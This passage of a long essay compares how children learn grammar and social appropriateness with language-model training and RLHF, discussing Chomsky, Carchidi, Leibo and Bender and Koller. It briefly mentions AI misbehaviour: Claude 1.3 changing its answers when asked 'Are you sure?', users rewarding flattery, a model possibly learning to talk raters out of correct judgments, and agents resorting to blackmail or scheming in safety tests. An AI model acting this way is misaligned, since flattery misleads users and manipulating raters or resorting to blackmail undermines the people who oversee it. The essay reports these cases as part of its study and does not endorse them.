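3. Children reliably arrive at the right rule anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learning procedure could do this from such poor evidence.
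5. Children must therefore have inborn biases, specific to language, that guide them to the right rule.

Good evidence supports the second and third steps in the case of questions. By one count, sentences from which a child could learn which rule is right make up less than 0.1% of the speech addressed to children. Yet children consistently follow the right rule from the age of about four years and seven months.

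Language models give a reason to doubt the fourth step. Piantadosi argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language* that they undermine virtually every strong claim that language is innate, because they acquire grammar simply by learning to predict text. But those models train on hundreds of billions of tokens, while a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of five. A learner with that much more evidence might not need the biases that a child needs.

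Yang and colleagues therefore trained small models on amounts of language that a child might plausibly encounter, about three-quarters of it transcribed speech in all but the largest collection. From the smaller collections they also removed the rare sentences that directly show which rule is right. They then gave the models pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and counted how often a model found the correct one more predictable. Guessing would score 50%:

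| A mistake that the rule forbids | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can the boy who swim will win?" | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% |
| "The boy said the girl likes himself." | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% |

(The scores are for transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. The largest collection kept the rare sentences.)

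With more text, the models got better at three of the four rules. They started barely above chance on questions, the textbook case, and never improved. Restoring the rare sentences made no consistent difference. The researchers also tried giving models biases like those that might help children, such as a short memory that lengthens during training. These biases improved the models' grammar in general but did not reliably help with the four rules. So a general learning procedure learns more than the fourth step suggests, but children still learn much more from the same amount of language. Their advantage need not come from inborn grammar, since children, unlike these models, can see what people are talking about, want things from them, and get answers.

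### Whether parents correct grammar

Linguists long thought that the replies children get did little to help them learn grammar. This mattered because Gold's theorem shows that some families of languages cannot be learned from correct examples alone. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon published an analysis of conversations between parents and three young children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah. They concluded, as Seedhouse quotes in a history of the debate, that explicit approval or disapproval of grammar was "extremely rare" and that there was not "even a shred of evidence" that approval depended on correct syntax.

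Parents' approval of what their children said depended much more on truth than on grammar. When Eve said of her mother, "He a girl", her mother told her that was right. When another child said in a grammatical sentence that Walt Disney was on television on Tuesday, he was told no, because it was on another day. Brown found it mildly paradoxical that this upbringing produces adults who speak grammatically but are not notably truthful.

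Brown and Hanlon had looked only for explicit approval and disapproval, and only in what the parent said immediately after the child spoke. In *Brown & Hanlon revisited* (1984), Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman studied 40 mothers and their children and confirmed the finding about approval. They also counted repetitions, and found that mothers of two-year-olds repeated their children's ungrammatical sentences more often than grammatical ones, often correcting them.

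Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, followed five children, three learning English and two learning French, between the ages of two and four. If a child says "I falled", her father may ask, "You fell? Where?" He is checking what she meant, but he has also given her the usual way of saying it. Since both versions mean the same thing, she can infer that the difference is a correction. The adults reformulated sentences with errors significantly more often than they repeated correct ones. They reformulated errors of pronunciation, word form, vocabulary and syntax at similar rates, and did so more often with younger children, who make more errors.

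The children noticed the adults' reformulations. They often repeated the corrected words, said "yeah" or "uh-huh", or took up new information. They also rejected reformulations when the adult had misunderstood them.

This shows that children get corrections and pay attention to them, but not that they need them to learn. Experiments with invented languages can test whether feedback is necessary, because the researchers control what they tell each learner. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues cite three such experiments in which people needed feedback to learn a complex pattern like the one that allows both "Mary gave the book to John" and "Mary gave John the book". Praise and correction both worked, even when learners received them only some of the time. But learning a small invented language in a laboratory is very different from learning a first language at home.

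Much of the disapproval children receive is also indirect. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* reports that in a large collection of conversations with children, words such as "yes" and "right" outnumber words such as "no" and "wrong" by about 20 to 1. It also reports that children revise an answer when somebody knowledgeable asks a neutral question about it. Inferring from the question that the answer was wrong is reasonable if satisfied adults usually say so. Claude 1.3 similarly changed its answers when asked "Are you sure?", though nothing indicated that the user knew better.

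### How parents teach politeness

Parents who don't correct a grammatical error such as "I falled" will still interrupt a conversation to make a child say thank you. In 1976, the American psycholinguist Jean Berko Gleason and her colleague Sandra Weintraub published recordings of 115 children visiting two houses on Halloween, when American children go from door to door asking for sweets. Only about a fifth of those under six said thank you, while most of those over eleven did. The researchers also accompanied two mothers and their children, and heard the mothers tell the children what to say at each door. The mothers cared that the children said the words but did not explain what they meant.

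In a 1980 laboratory study, Esther Greif and Gleason observed 22 children aged two to five, each with a parent. An assistant came in, greeted the child, gave the child a present and later said goodbye. The children seldom said "hi", "thanks" or "goodbye" unprompted, and they said "thanks" least often. But their parents prompted them, and the children usually complied.

The psychologist Judith Becker observed that most researchers had studied how parents respond to children's grammar, so there was little evidence about how parents teach children to use language appropriately. She recorded a few families at home and found that parents often corrected manners indirectly. A parent who asks "What's the magic word?" tells the child that something is missing but leaves her to work out what it is.

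Telling a child "Say thank you" is most like the stage of a chatbot's training in which the model imitates sample replies, because the parent supplies the exact words. Asking "What's the magic word?" is more like a rater's judgment. Parents therefore teach politeness both by example and by judgment. The evidence for this is good, although it comes from small numbers of mostly American families.

However, fixed phrases are the easiest part of politeness. The child at the funeral needed to know that a question she could have asked on any other day would hurt her grandmother that afternoon. Parents can't prepare children for every such occasion, so children have to work out much of this from what they see happen to other people.

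### An early readiness to find rules

Children may be born with a tendency to look for social rules, though they have to learn the rules themselves, such as what to wear to a funeral or how to address a judge, because these vary. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments in which two- and three-year-olds inferred a norm after seeing an action once, and objected when somebody broke it. In one experiment, by Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues in 2008, an adult showed children how to play a simple game with an invented name. A puppet then said it would play the same game and did something different. Many of the three-year-olds protested or tried to show the puppet the right way to play, though nobody had told them there was a wrong way. By the age of six, children will make a sacrifice to punish a selfish child they have never met for treating another stranger unfairly.

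These experiments show that the tendency is in place by the age of three and needs few examples. They don't prove that it is inborn, because a three-year-old has had time to learn that adults care how things are done. One demonstration is compatible with many different rules, or with no rule at all, so a child who takes it to show how the game is played has a strong inductive bias towards assuming that a rule exists and applies to everyone. The child then learns from experience what the rule is.

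### People as completers of patterns

In 2024, Leibo and colleagues published a theory of appropriateness meant to explain how people learn and follow such rules. It starts from five features of appropriateness. One is that it depends on context, including the situation, the culture and the speakers' relationship. A man may make a bitter joke about his own father, but a friend who agrees too heartily that the father is "the worst" has probably gone too far.

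Appropriateness is also arbitrary, in that a community could have settled on a different standard, such as another colour for funerals. People can still care about it enormously. Religious dissenters in seventeenth-century Russia accepted persecution rather than cross themselves with three fingers instead of two.

Acting appropriately is usually automatic. In a story that Leibo and colleagues take from the philosopher Peter Railton, a woman named Martha stays overnight at an old college friend's home. Looking for something to read in bed, she passes over the friend's diaries without a thought. In the morning she helps herself to food from the fridge. She would have to think much harder about whether to call a former exchange student in Tokyo, because she doesn't know how he would take the call.

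Standards can also change fast. In one experiment, once about a quarter of a group had committed to a new convention, everyone else adopted it. People enforce standards through sanctions, which come mostly from bystanders and gossips rather than from the person wronged. Everyone who hears about a sanction learns from it.

To explain these features, Leibo and colleagues suggest thinking of a person as having something like a language model in the brain. The person acts as if answering three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this? The theory has three main parts. A memory stores past events, a "global workspace" holds whatever is relevant at the moment, and a prediction network continues the pattern it finds there. In symbols, the person's next action a is a random draw from the network's probabilities:

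a ~ p( · | z(o, m) )

Here o is what the person observes, m is the person's memory, z is what the workspace holds as a result, and p is the prediction network. The formula contains no reward for the person to maximize. Sanctions work by changing what the person remembers. Somebody is sensitive to disapproval if

p(a | z(o, m′)) < p(a | z(o, m))

where m′ is the same memory as m, except that at least one similar action in it met with disapproval. Suppose a girl at the graveside hears her aunt hiss "Not now, Frank" when her uncle brings up the will. Nobody has scolded the girl, but at the next funeral she is less likely to ask who gets the house. If she recalls such scenes often enough, the prediction network itself absorbs the lesson, a process that Leibo and colleagues call consolidation. As an adult, she may have forgotten Uncle Frank entirely, and yet it doesn't occur to her to mention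 money at a funeral.

The theory predicts that newcomers to a group will adopt its norms, provided they can recognize disapproval. Newcomers sometimes miss it. When the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with an Inuit group in northern Canada, she missed repeated warnings that her displays of emotion were inappropriate, and her hosts had to use increasingly strong sanctions before she understood.

Leibo and colleagues also distinguish explicit from implicit norms. A norm is explicit if the community has a standard wording for it, as with laws and proverbs. People can reason from that wording to new cases, as courts do. An implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone, has no agreed wording. The two can conflict, as on a road where the posted limit is 65 miles an hour but everyone expects drivers to go 75.

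A rater may apply explicit rules or implicit norms. If she has a detailed rubric, she applies rules that the company wrote. If she is simply asked which of two condolences is kinder, she has to rely on implicit norms. A model trained on her judgments might learn the company's rules from the first task and something closer to her own manners from the second.

### Objections to the theory

Leibo and colleagues concede that theories based on reward can explain the same facts as their own theory. If a good enough prediction network is given the goal of scoring as many points as possible in a game, it will choose the move that scores the most, so their theory can imitate any theory based on reward. They prefer their own because it is simpler and can explain where people's tastes come from. But because their theory can imitate all its rivals, it rules out very little. It is also less simple than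 it looks, because the prediction network starts with the social common sense of a model trained on a huge body of text, and a theory of how children become tactful has to explain where that common sense comes from.

Children learn what is appropriate to say without reading large amounts of internet text. The small models trained on about as much language as a child encounters learned grammar less efficiently than children do, and the three-year-olds inferred a rule from one demonstration. The theory may therefore describe an adult's habits better than a child's learning.

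The claim that appropriateness is arbitrary also fits some norms much better than others. Yellow would become appropriate at funerals if everyone agreed to wear it, but a widow would still be hurt to hear that her husband had been a bore, even if everyone agreed that it was fine to tell her. Elliot Turiel and other developmental psychologists found that children draw this distinction early. Young children think it would be all right to break a rule about dress if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting somebody would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. A child who notices her grandmother's grief has a reason not to ask about death even if nobody would disapprove.

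The theory allows for this, since the workspace can contain the fact that Granny is sad, and Leibo and colleagues accept that people also have reasons for acting that don't involve sanctions. But that means sanctions explain only part of what the child learns. She also has to understand how words affect people, which she can learn partly from seeing their faces and partly from having been hurt herself.

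### How far the comparison with RLHF holds

Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues call RLHF "idealized language feedback". Physicists idealize when they ignore friction, which is harmless if friction only complicates a process that would happen anyway. Comparing RLHF with the feedback children get is misleading if RLHF leaves out something that makes children's feedback work, rather than just complications.

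In one respect, RLHF gives clearer feedback than children get. The procedure labels every judgment as a judgment, so disapproval can't go unnoticed the way it did with Briggs. The child at the funeral had to decide what her grandmother's laugh meant. A rater also always marks one reply as worse than another, whereas children rarely hear the word "wrong".

Raters judge only replies, usually from the model they are training, whereas a child also learns a great deal from what happens to other people. According to Leibo and colleagues, hearing about a sanction can teach as much as receiving one. The nearest equivalent in a model's training is the pretraining text, which includes family quarrels, advice columns and gossip. RLHF corresponds to the narrower set of occasions when somebody reacts to what the child herself has said, so comparing it with all of children's social learning overstates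 the role of RLHF and understates that of pretraining.

Even on those occasions, the child often learns more than whether her remark was appropriate. When her mother told her that Granny was sad, she could also infer that she shouldn't joke with Granny that afternoon and should be careful with other people who have lost someone. A comparison between two replies doesn't include such a reason. If someone only frowns at the child, she isn't given a reason either, but she can see whom everyone is looking at and who has started to cry.

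She can also answer back. If her father walks in late and tells her off for shouting at her brother, she can say that her brother is in the garden and asked her to shout. The children in Chouinard and Clark's study did something similar when they rejected a correction based on a misunderstanding. A learner who can correct the judge gets better judgments, but a model in ordinary RLHF cannot tell a rater that the bereaved user had asked for no more condolences. Developers could restore some of this ability by letting a model point to the relevant part of the conversation and letting the rater reconsider, although a model might also learn to talk raters out of correct judgments.

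The stakes also differ. A rude child may lose a friend or make her grandmother cry, while a model that loses a comparison has its weights changed slightly. Training can change the weights whether or not the model cares about anything, so learning from verdicts doesn't require the learner to have a stake. But the judge's stake affects the quality of the verdicts. Parents have to live with the person they are bringing up, and the parents in Brown and Hanlon's transcripts told their children when they got something wrong. A stranger paid to compare replies has less reason to care what the model becomes, and a user who clicks a thumbs-up may just be enjoying the flattery.

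People also keep learning manners throughout their lives, as they change jobs, move abroad or raise teenagers. A chatbot's developers usually fix its numbers before release and change them only in a later round of training. It can still adapt within a conversation, much as people, in Leibo and colleagues' theory, can act on a recent memory before consolidating it. Leibo and colleagues would like users and communities to be able to sanction chatbots directly, so that each group could teach them its own norms. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings suggests that this would need care. Unless chatbots can learn in some such way or remember earlier conversations, the bereaved user who asked for no more condolences will have to repeat her request in the next conversation, though she would have had to tell a friend only once.

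## The objection that human language use is free and a model's is caused

A month after the funeral of a woman's father, a friend might call her, tell her about a film, and mention him once in passing. Nobody asked the friend to call, and nobody could have predicted from the friend's surroundings what she would say, yet the woman may feel that it was exactly right. A chatbot writes only in response to a message, and its reply follows from that message and the numbers that training has fixed. Some philosophers and linguists think this difference matters more than any difference in how people and chatbots learn. They hold that human speech suits situations that don't cause it, and that a machine whose inputs cause its replies can't relate to a situation in the same way, however many human judgments it trains on.

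### Descartes's test

In 1637, René Descartes asked how anyone could tell a person from a machine that looked and moved exactly like one. He thought the human body worked like a machine, but he made an exception for speech. He granted that a machine might utter words, even particular words when something acted on it, but he thought it could never arrange them in varied ways so as "appositely to reply to what is said in its presence", as even the dullest people can. He concluded that anything that could do this must have a mind, by which he meant an immaterial soul.

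His follower Géraud de Cordemoy set a more demanding test in 1668. He would credit another being with a mind if its signs had no fixed connection with its own state, fitted the signs he had made, and gave him new ideas related to what he was already thinking. Suppose the woman says she can't face clearing out her father's shed, and her friend replies that her father would have haunted anyone who tidied it. The reply fits her remark and gives her a new thought.

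Chatbots are mechanisms, and they now give apt replies on most subjects, which undermines Descartes's inference from apt replies to a soul. His modern defenders instead start from the fact that a chatbot is a mechanism and conclude that its replies, however apt they look, aren't appropriate in the way a person's are.

### Chomsky's three features of ordinary speech

Chomsky drew on these writings in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), where he described what he called the creative aspect of language use. Ordinary speech is unbounded, because people have no fixed stock of things to say. It is stimulus-free, meaning a situation may elicit a remark but doesn't cause it. It is also appropriate to the situation and makes sense to those who hear it. Speech is creative in Chomsky's sense only if it has all three features. A smoke alarm is appropriate when it goes off in a fire, but it has only one message,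 and smoke triggers it. A program that strings random words together never runs out of new strings, but they make no sense.

If situations don't cause speech, something else must connect the two. Chomsky called this connection "the much more obscure relation of appropriateness" in 1975, in a passage that Carchidi quotes. In 1988 he described it partly in terms of listeners, who recognize a remark as appropriate, might have reacted in a similar way themselves, and have thoughts that correspond to the speaker's. The philosopher James McGilvray, who has written about Chomsky, adds that appropriateness can't just mean serving a goal. The friend's talk about the film, for example, served no particular goal.

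Chomsky did not claim to explain any of this, and he thought it would probably remain a mystery why a person says one thing and not another. Linguists did have a way to study the system that makes sentences possible, because Alan Turing and other mathematicians had worked out in the 1930s how a finite device could produce endlessly many outputs.

### The criticism of Skinner

Much of the case that stimuli don't cause speech rests on Chomsky's 1959 review of *Verbal Behavior*, a book in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner explained speech as responses controlled by stimuli. On Skinner's account, if someone sees a red chair and says "red", the colour controls her response, and if she says "chair", the object's being a chair controls it. But both properties were there whichever word she said. She might also have said that the chair was ugly, or that her father used to have one like it, and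 Skinner could have found a controlling property for those remarks too. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response," Chomsky wrote. If psychologists can identify a stimulus only after the response, they can't use it to predict what someone will say. Chomsky concluded that Skinner was describing the speaker's mind while claiming to describe her surroundings.

This is a strong objection to Skinner, who had looked for the causes of speech in the speaker's environment. It has much less bearing on causes inside the speaker, such as a memory the chair brought back. But according to McGilvray, Chomsky uses "stimulus-free" to mean "uncaused", a far stronger claim.

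### Carchidi's argument about RLHF

Carchidi, an independent researcher in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, applied these ideas to chatbots in 2024. His argument about RLHF has roughly these steps:

1. When people use language appropriately, the situation does not cause what they say, and what they say need not serve a set goal.
2. RLHF has a set goal, which is to make a model's replies meet users' expectations of what is useful, ethical and legal.
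3. A chatbot's replies therefore have only functional appropriateness, which means that they suit a situation only because people have shaped them to serve their purposes.
4. A chatbot's inputs also cause its replies.
5. A base model would not need this training if it could already use language appropriately.
6. So neither a base model nor a chatbot trained with RLHF uses language appropriately in the sense that people do.

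To support the claim about inputs, Carchidi argues that a language model won't leave a message unanswered, change the way it produces text, or start a conversation unless someone has instructed it to. He accepts that models may pass Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. But the machine has no choice about playing, and Turing proposed the game to avoid asking whether machines think, a question he considered too meaningless to discuss.

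Carchidi also doubts that human judgments could ever supply what is missing, because RLHF depends on examples of good and bad replies and nobody has a theory that lists which remarks suit which circumstances. But the lack of such a list is one of the main reasons for using RLHF. The linguist Mark Baker argues that people recognize an appropriate remark by abduction, or reasoning to the best explanation, and suspects that no computer can do this. But understanding implied meaning also seems to take something like abduction, and GPT-4 could match the average person on Ruis and colleagues' test of that understanding.

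Carchidi's 2026 preprint, *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, distinguishes productivity, the ability to produce new structures, from creativity, the free and appropriate use of that ability. The title's terms come from Chomsky, who attributed to Descartes the view that a machine may be impelled to act in a certain way but cannot be inclined to. A person who hears of a death may feel inclined to write a gentle letter and still put it off. Carchidi holds that a language model is only ever impelled. He says this even of the OpenAI model that disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and calls such a model "productive, but unfree".

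Carchidi extends the argument to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gathers information, acts, checks the result and repeats. He cites a catalogue of eighteen agent designs and finds that all of them serve goals people have set. He also discusses Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, the agents published more than 120,000 posts, discussed forming unions and founded a religion called Crustafarianism. But people had to register the agents and tell them what to post about, and the underlying software periodically prompted them to take part. Carchidi concludes that the agents' behaviour still depended on identifiable inputs.

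### Whether an unidentified cause is an absent cause

The claim that situations don't cause human speech is the hardest to support. Carchidi anticipates the reply that speech has causes too tangled to trace, like those that move a leaf in the wind. He answers that this reply assumes what is in dispute. That is fair, but a failure to find causes is good evidence that there are none only if the search would probably have found them.

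Suppose someone thinks speech is equally likely to have causes or to have none. If it has causes, and they lie mostly in the state of a brain with tens of billions of cells, psychologists who study only the speaker's surroundings might fail to find them 99% of the time. If it has none, they will fail every time. Their failure therefore shifts the odds only from even to 100 to 99 in favor of speech having no causes.

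Speech can also be free of control by stimuli and still have causes. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, what a person does next depends on their memory as well as on what they observe. Two mourners who see the same coffin may say different things because they remember different things about the dead man. The coffin and their memories together might determine what each of them says, even though the coffin alone doesn't. Even if the theory is wrong, it shows that Chomsky's criticism of Skinner is compatible with causes inside the speaker.

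Carchidi (2025), in *Rescuing Mind from the Machines*, replies that a physical cause in the brain would explain only how the parts of a sentence combine, not how the sentence gets its meaning. In the preprint he adds that even a complete map of the processes behind speech wouldn't explain how a remark fits its context. But a speaker's history of learning might explain that fit. When the girl who heard her aunt hiss at Uncle Frank keeps quiet about money at the next funeral, physical changes in her brain cause her to act appropriately, and her past explains why they have that effect. Whether such a history could also give words their meaning is a separate dispute.

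### Whether a prompt controls a reply

Chomsky's criticism of Skinner applies to a chatbot too. An observer who sees only the message about the father's death and the phone contract can't tell whether the reply will begin with sympathy, the death certificate or a question about which company it is. Saying after the reply arrives that the word "died" controlled its opening is as circular as Skinner's account of the red chair.

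Carchidi says that the stimulus controlling a model is easy to identify, because an output predictably follows an input on any subject. But that regularity lets us predict only that the model will reply, while appropriateness depends on what it says. By the same standard, stimuli would also control a shop assistant who answers whenever a customer speaks to him.

Engineers can, however, restore a chatbot to an earlier state, send it the same message with the same random numbers, and usually get the same reply. Nobody can return the friend to the moment before she picked up the phone, so we can't test whether she would say the same words again. The causes of a chatbot's replies are therefore easier to demonstrate, but that isn't evidence that the friend's words had no causes.

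Chatbots also do nothing between messages. This matters for tact, because a chatbot that only answers can't ring someone a month after a funeral. But engineers could have a program start the model every morning and let it either write to that person or send nothing. Carchidi would presumably count the program's signal as the controlling stimulus. But the friend's brain never runs without input either. The friend might have rung because she saw the date, or because the film starred an actor the father liked. The difference seems to be one of degree, and it depends partly on how engineers choose to run the model.

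### What chance and long tasks change

Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same message can get different replies. In the earlier example with β = 1, preference training left a chatbot that wrote the gentle reply with probability 0.45 and the brusque one with probability 0.55. The chance that it writes the same reply three times in a row is only about a quarter:

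0.45³ + 0.55³ = 0.26

Carchidi is right that randomness doesn't make a model's language use free. In *Rescuing Mind from the Machines*, he points out that a fruit fly doesn't show free will by varying its turns at random. Similarly, a person who chose a condolence letter by rolling dice would be no freer than one who always sent the same letter.

But Carchidi also says that human speech is neither determined nor random, and it is hard to see what behaviour would fit that description. Consider the probability that a speaker makes a particular remark, given her whole history, including what is going on in her brain. If one remark has a probability of 1, her history determines what she says. Otherwise chance plays some part, even if a few fitting remarks share nearly all the probability. Someone could reply that free choices have no probabilities, but no observation could confirm this, because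 nobody has the same history twice. The claim must therefore be about where speech comes from, which we can't settle by observing what people say.

The philosopher John Collins, whom Carchidi quotes, writes that it is as if the speaker "has harnessed randomness" in a meaningful and appropriate way. This almost literally describes a trained chatbot, which picks its replies at random, with probabilities that training has concentrated on suitable ones.

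Long tasks make the controlling stimulus harder to identify. Suppose the woman asks an agent in March to deal with her father's paperwork. In June the registrar emails about a misspelt name. The agent finds a note saying she wants no more condolences, and writes to tell her plainly what to sign. Her instruction, the email and the note all contributed to that message, but nobody could have predicted its wording from the instruction. An observer would have to study the message itself or experiment on the agent's internal state to find out which input mattered. Carchidi can still say that the inputs together caused the message, but not that the link is simple.

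Carchidi describes agents that resort to blackmail or scheming in safety tests as malfunctioning. On his account, a machine functions if it does what people want and malfunctions if it doesn't, so neither obedience nor disobedience could show that it was inclined to do something. He says that to behave creatively, a machine would have to act purposefully without depending on identifiable inputs, and people would have to judge its actions appropriate without treating it as an extension of themselves. That last condition depends partly on the judges' attitude, which the machine may be unable to change.

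### Set goals and untrained models

The claim that RLHF yields only functional appropriateness confuses the goal of the training with the purpose of what the learner later says. Parents who make a child say thank you on Halloween may only want the neighbours to think well of the family. Twenty years later, the same person may thank a nurse and mean it. A remark can also serve an obvious goal and still be appropriate, as when the woman messages the electrician to change the appointment. To exclude chatbots, Carchidi needs the stronger claim that their replies can only serve the goal of their training.

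Sycophancy gives that claim some support, but the amount of sycophancy varies with the model and the feedback, so training towards a goal doesn't explain it by itself.

Chomsky's own description of appropriateness also relies on listeners recognizing that a remark fits, and raters record a similar judgment. If this recognition helps make a friend's remark appropriate, it would be odd for it to make a chatbot's remark merely functional. Carchidi could answer that Chomsky also required the listeners' thoughts to correspond to the speaker's, and that a chatbot has no thoughts. The objection would then depend on whether a model can mean anything, and would have little to do with the goal of RLHF.

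The inference about base models is even weaker. Needing further training shows that a base model doesn't reliably choose the right manner by default. It may still have the ability, just as an actor who needs to be told whether to play the judge or the drunk may be able to play both. Lin and colleagues got courteous replies from base models by changing only the prompt.

### Whether any machine could pass

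A robot that had grown up in a human family for twenty years, without paid raters, would still have circuits that cause its replies. If being caused rules out appropriate speech, the robot fails for the same reason as a chatbot, so the objection does not depend on RLHF.

Carchidi allows that silicon might in principle support creative language use, and he imagines a machine that acts without the prompting that language models need. He thinks this would probably take a very different design, with separate modules built in. But modules also compute outputs from inputs, and he admits that it isn't clear how any computation could escape the bounds of its input. So he can't object to a chatbot merely because its inputs cause its replies, unless he also excludes the machine he imagines.

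The philosopher Georges Rey thinks human speech is caused too. In a 2020 passage that Carchidi quotes, Rey calls it "every bit as 'compelled' as the state and motions of any machine". If Rey is right, people don't meet Carchidi's standard either, so that standard can't distinguish their sense of appropriateness from a chatbot's.

Many philosophers think that an action can be both caused and free, provided it has the right causes, such as the person's own reasons. This view, called compatibilism, makes better sense of tact. The friend rang because she knew that visitors tend to stop coming after a few weeks. If the woman's loneliness had played no part in causing the call, its timing would have been luck. Similarly, a chatbot's gentle opening should depend on the user's bereavement, through an internal state that represents it, and not just on the word "died". Researchers look for such causes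 by altering a model's internal states. For a compatibilist, finding one would be evidence that the model has a sense of appropriateness.

### Language models as models of creative speech

Chomsky's view that creative language use may be beyond science has also been challenged directly in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that language models can serve as model systems for studying language, much as mice do in biology, without replacing linguistic theory. Twenty-five commentaries from other researchers accompany the article.

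One of these, published on 1 July 2026, is about creative language use. Sripada, McInnerney and Lewis (2026), in *Large language models illuminate the mechanistic underpinnings of the creative aspect of language use*, call language models the first viable scientific models of this ability. They name four mechanisms that may explain it. Models represent a vast number of features, which lets them distinguish fine shades of meaning and context. Attention, the operation by which a model gives some parts of the preceding text more weight than others, picks out the details that matter. Models also generate text one token at a time:

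p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | c) = p(w₁ | c) · p(w₂ | c, w₁) · … · p(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here c is the context and each w is a token. A model with ten plausible choices at each of twenty steps could write 10²⁰ different sentences without needing a stored list of them. The last mechanism is reinforcement learning, which uses feedback to fit what the model says to the goals of the situation and to what is appropriate in it.

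Sripada and colleagues concede that models often have trouble with irony and indirect requests, and that the most impressive ones learn from far more language than any child hears. They also leave open whether people have inborn mechanisms for creative speech. They treat these differences as subjects for research.

Their commentary answers only part of Carchidi's objection. They define creative use as freely selecting a fitting utterance in a way that goes beyond fixed associations between stimulus and response, and they don't require the selection to be uncaused. Carchidi could accept all four mechanisms and still deny that a model is free. But the mechanisms weaken the argument that no causal account could explain how a varied stream of new remarks fits the situation. They offer such an account for chatbots, though people may not work in the same way.

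Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, argues that there is little reason to expect language models to work like human minds. He imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become superb conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. Their skill would not imply that their brains work like ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Resnik considers language models useful tools but poor models of the mind. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal if they found sharks whose brains were easy to examine.

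Resnik objects to treating language models as scientific models of people, but that objection doesn't show that the models lack a sense of appropriateness. If the aliens always knew what to say to a widow, most people would probably credit them with tact, whatever their brains were like.

Other commentators disagree more about grammar than about creative use. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call the models useless for linguistics because they analyse strings of words, while human language comes from a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the models often learn languages with unnatural rules as easily as real ones. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system trained on strings can still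 learn hierarchical structure. They add that in a study they worked on, every unnatural variant was harder to learn than English.

*Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) sides with the models. It notes that researchers can recover a base model's sense of grammar from the probabilities it gives to words, but that base models seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical when asked. So a model may need post-training to state a judgment it could already make in another form.

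In their response, Futrell and Mahowald share Sripada and colleagues' optimism. They suggest that models that take in images and other information besides text could choose what to say based on a situation that nobody has put into words. They agree with commentators that models trained only to predict text lack the social goals of human speakers, and they recommend supplying those goals through RLHF, interaction between models, and tasks set in the world. Carchidi thinks that the goal RLHF gives a model rules out real appropriateness, while Futrell and Mahowald think that communicative goals are part of what base models were missing. Futrell and Mahowald's view fits ordinary language use better, since people who write letters of condolence usually have the goal of comforting someone.

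### Which claim about models the objection reaches

Carchidi does not object to the claim about behaviour. He accepts that chatbots' outputs suit the situation in a functional sense, and says that each generation of chatbots conforms better to human judgments.

The objection also doesn't affect the claim about representation. Discussing the unit distance disproof, Carchidi writes that the model's relation to its environment would remain functional even if its internal structures let it "know" or "understand" that the disproof was right. A model could therefore contain accurate information about what a grieving user needs, use it to choose its words, and still lack creativity in his sense.

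If the objection succeeds, it counts only against the claim that a model understands appropriateness as people do, because people would have a freedom in using language that the model lacks. It wouldn't show that raters' judgments are the wrong kind of training. A model never trained on them would also lack that freedom, because its inputs would still cause its replies.

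## The objections from meaning, norms and biology

Carchidi objects to how a chatbot's words are caused. Other critics would object even if people's words were caused in just the same way. Suppose a chatbot tells the bereaved woman, "I'm so sorry about your father." One critic doubts that these words are about her father, because the chatbot has only ever processed text. Another doubts that the chatbot can make a mistake about what to say to her, because it isn't accountable to anyone. Others think that only a living thing could understand a death.

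### The octopus and the telegraph

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) By "form" they mean the observable side of language, such as sounds or marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across:

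M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains each pair (e, i) in which people can use e to convey i. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. The intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. The argument then runs:

1. Learning meaning requires learning which expressions go with which intents.
2. A model that only learns to predict text receives the expressions and never the intents.
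3. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to recover the pairs.
4. So such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller illustrate this by imagining two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never seen a coconut, replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way. But when a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

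Chatbots have since got much better at such emergencies. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that newer models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. In their retelling of the story, the castaways may never notice the switch. Bender and Koller could still hold that the octopus's words mean nothing and that A supplies all the meaning by assuming somebody meant something. But the octopus's failure with the bear was supposed to show what it hadn't learned, and without that failure Bender and Koller's third premise has much less support.

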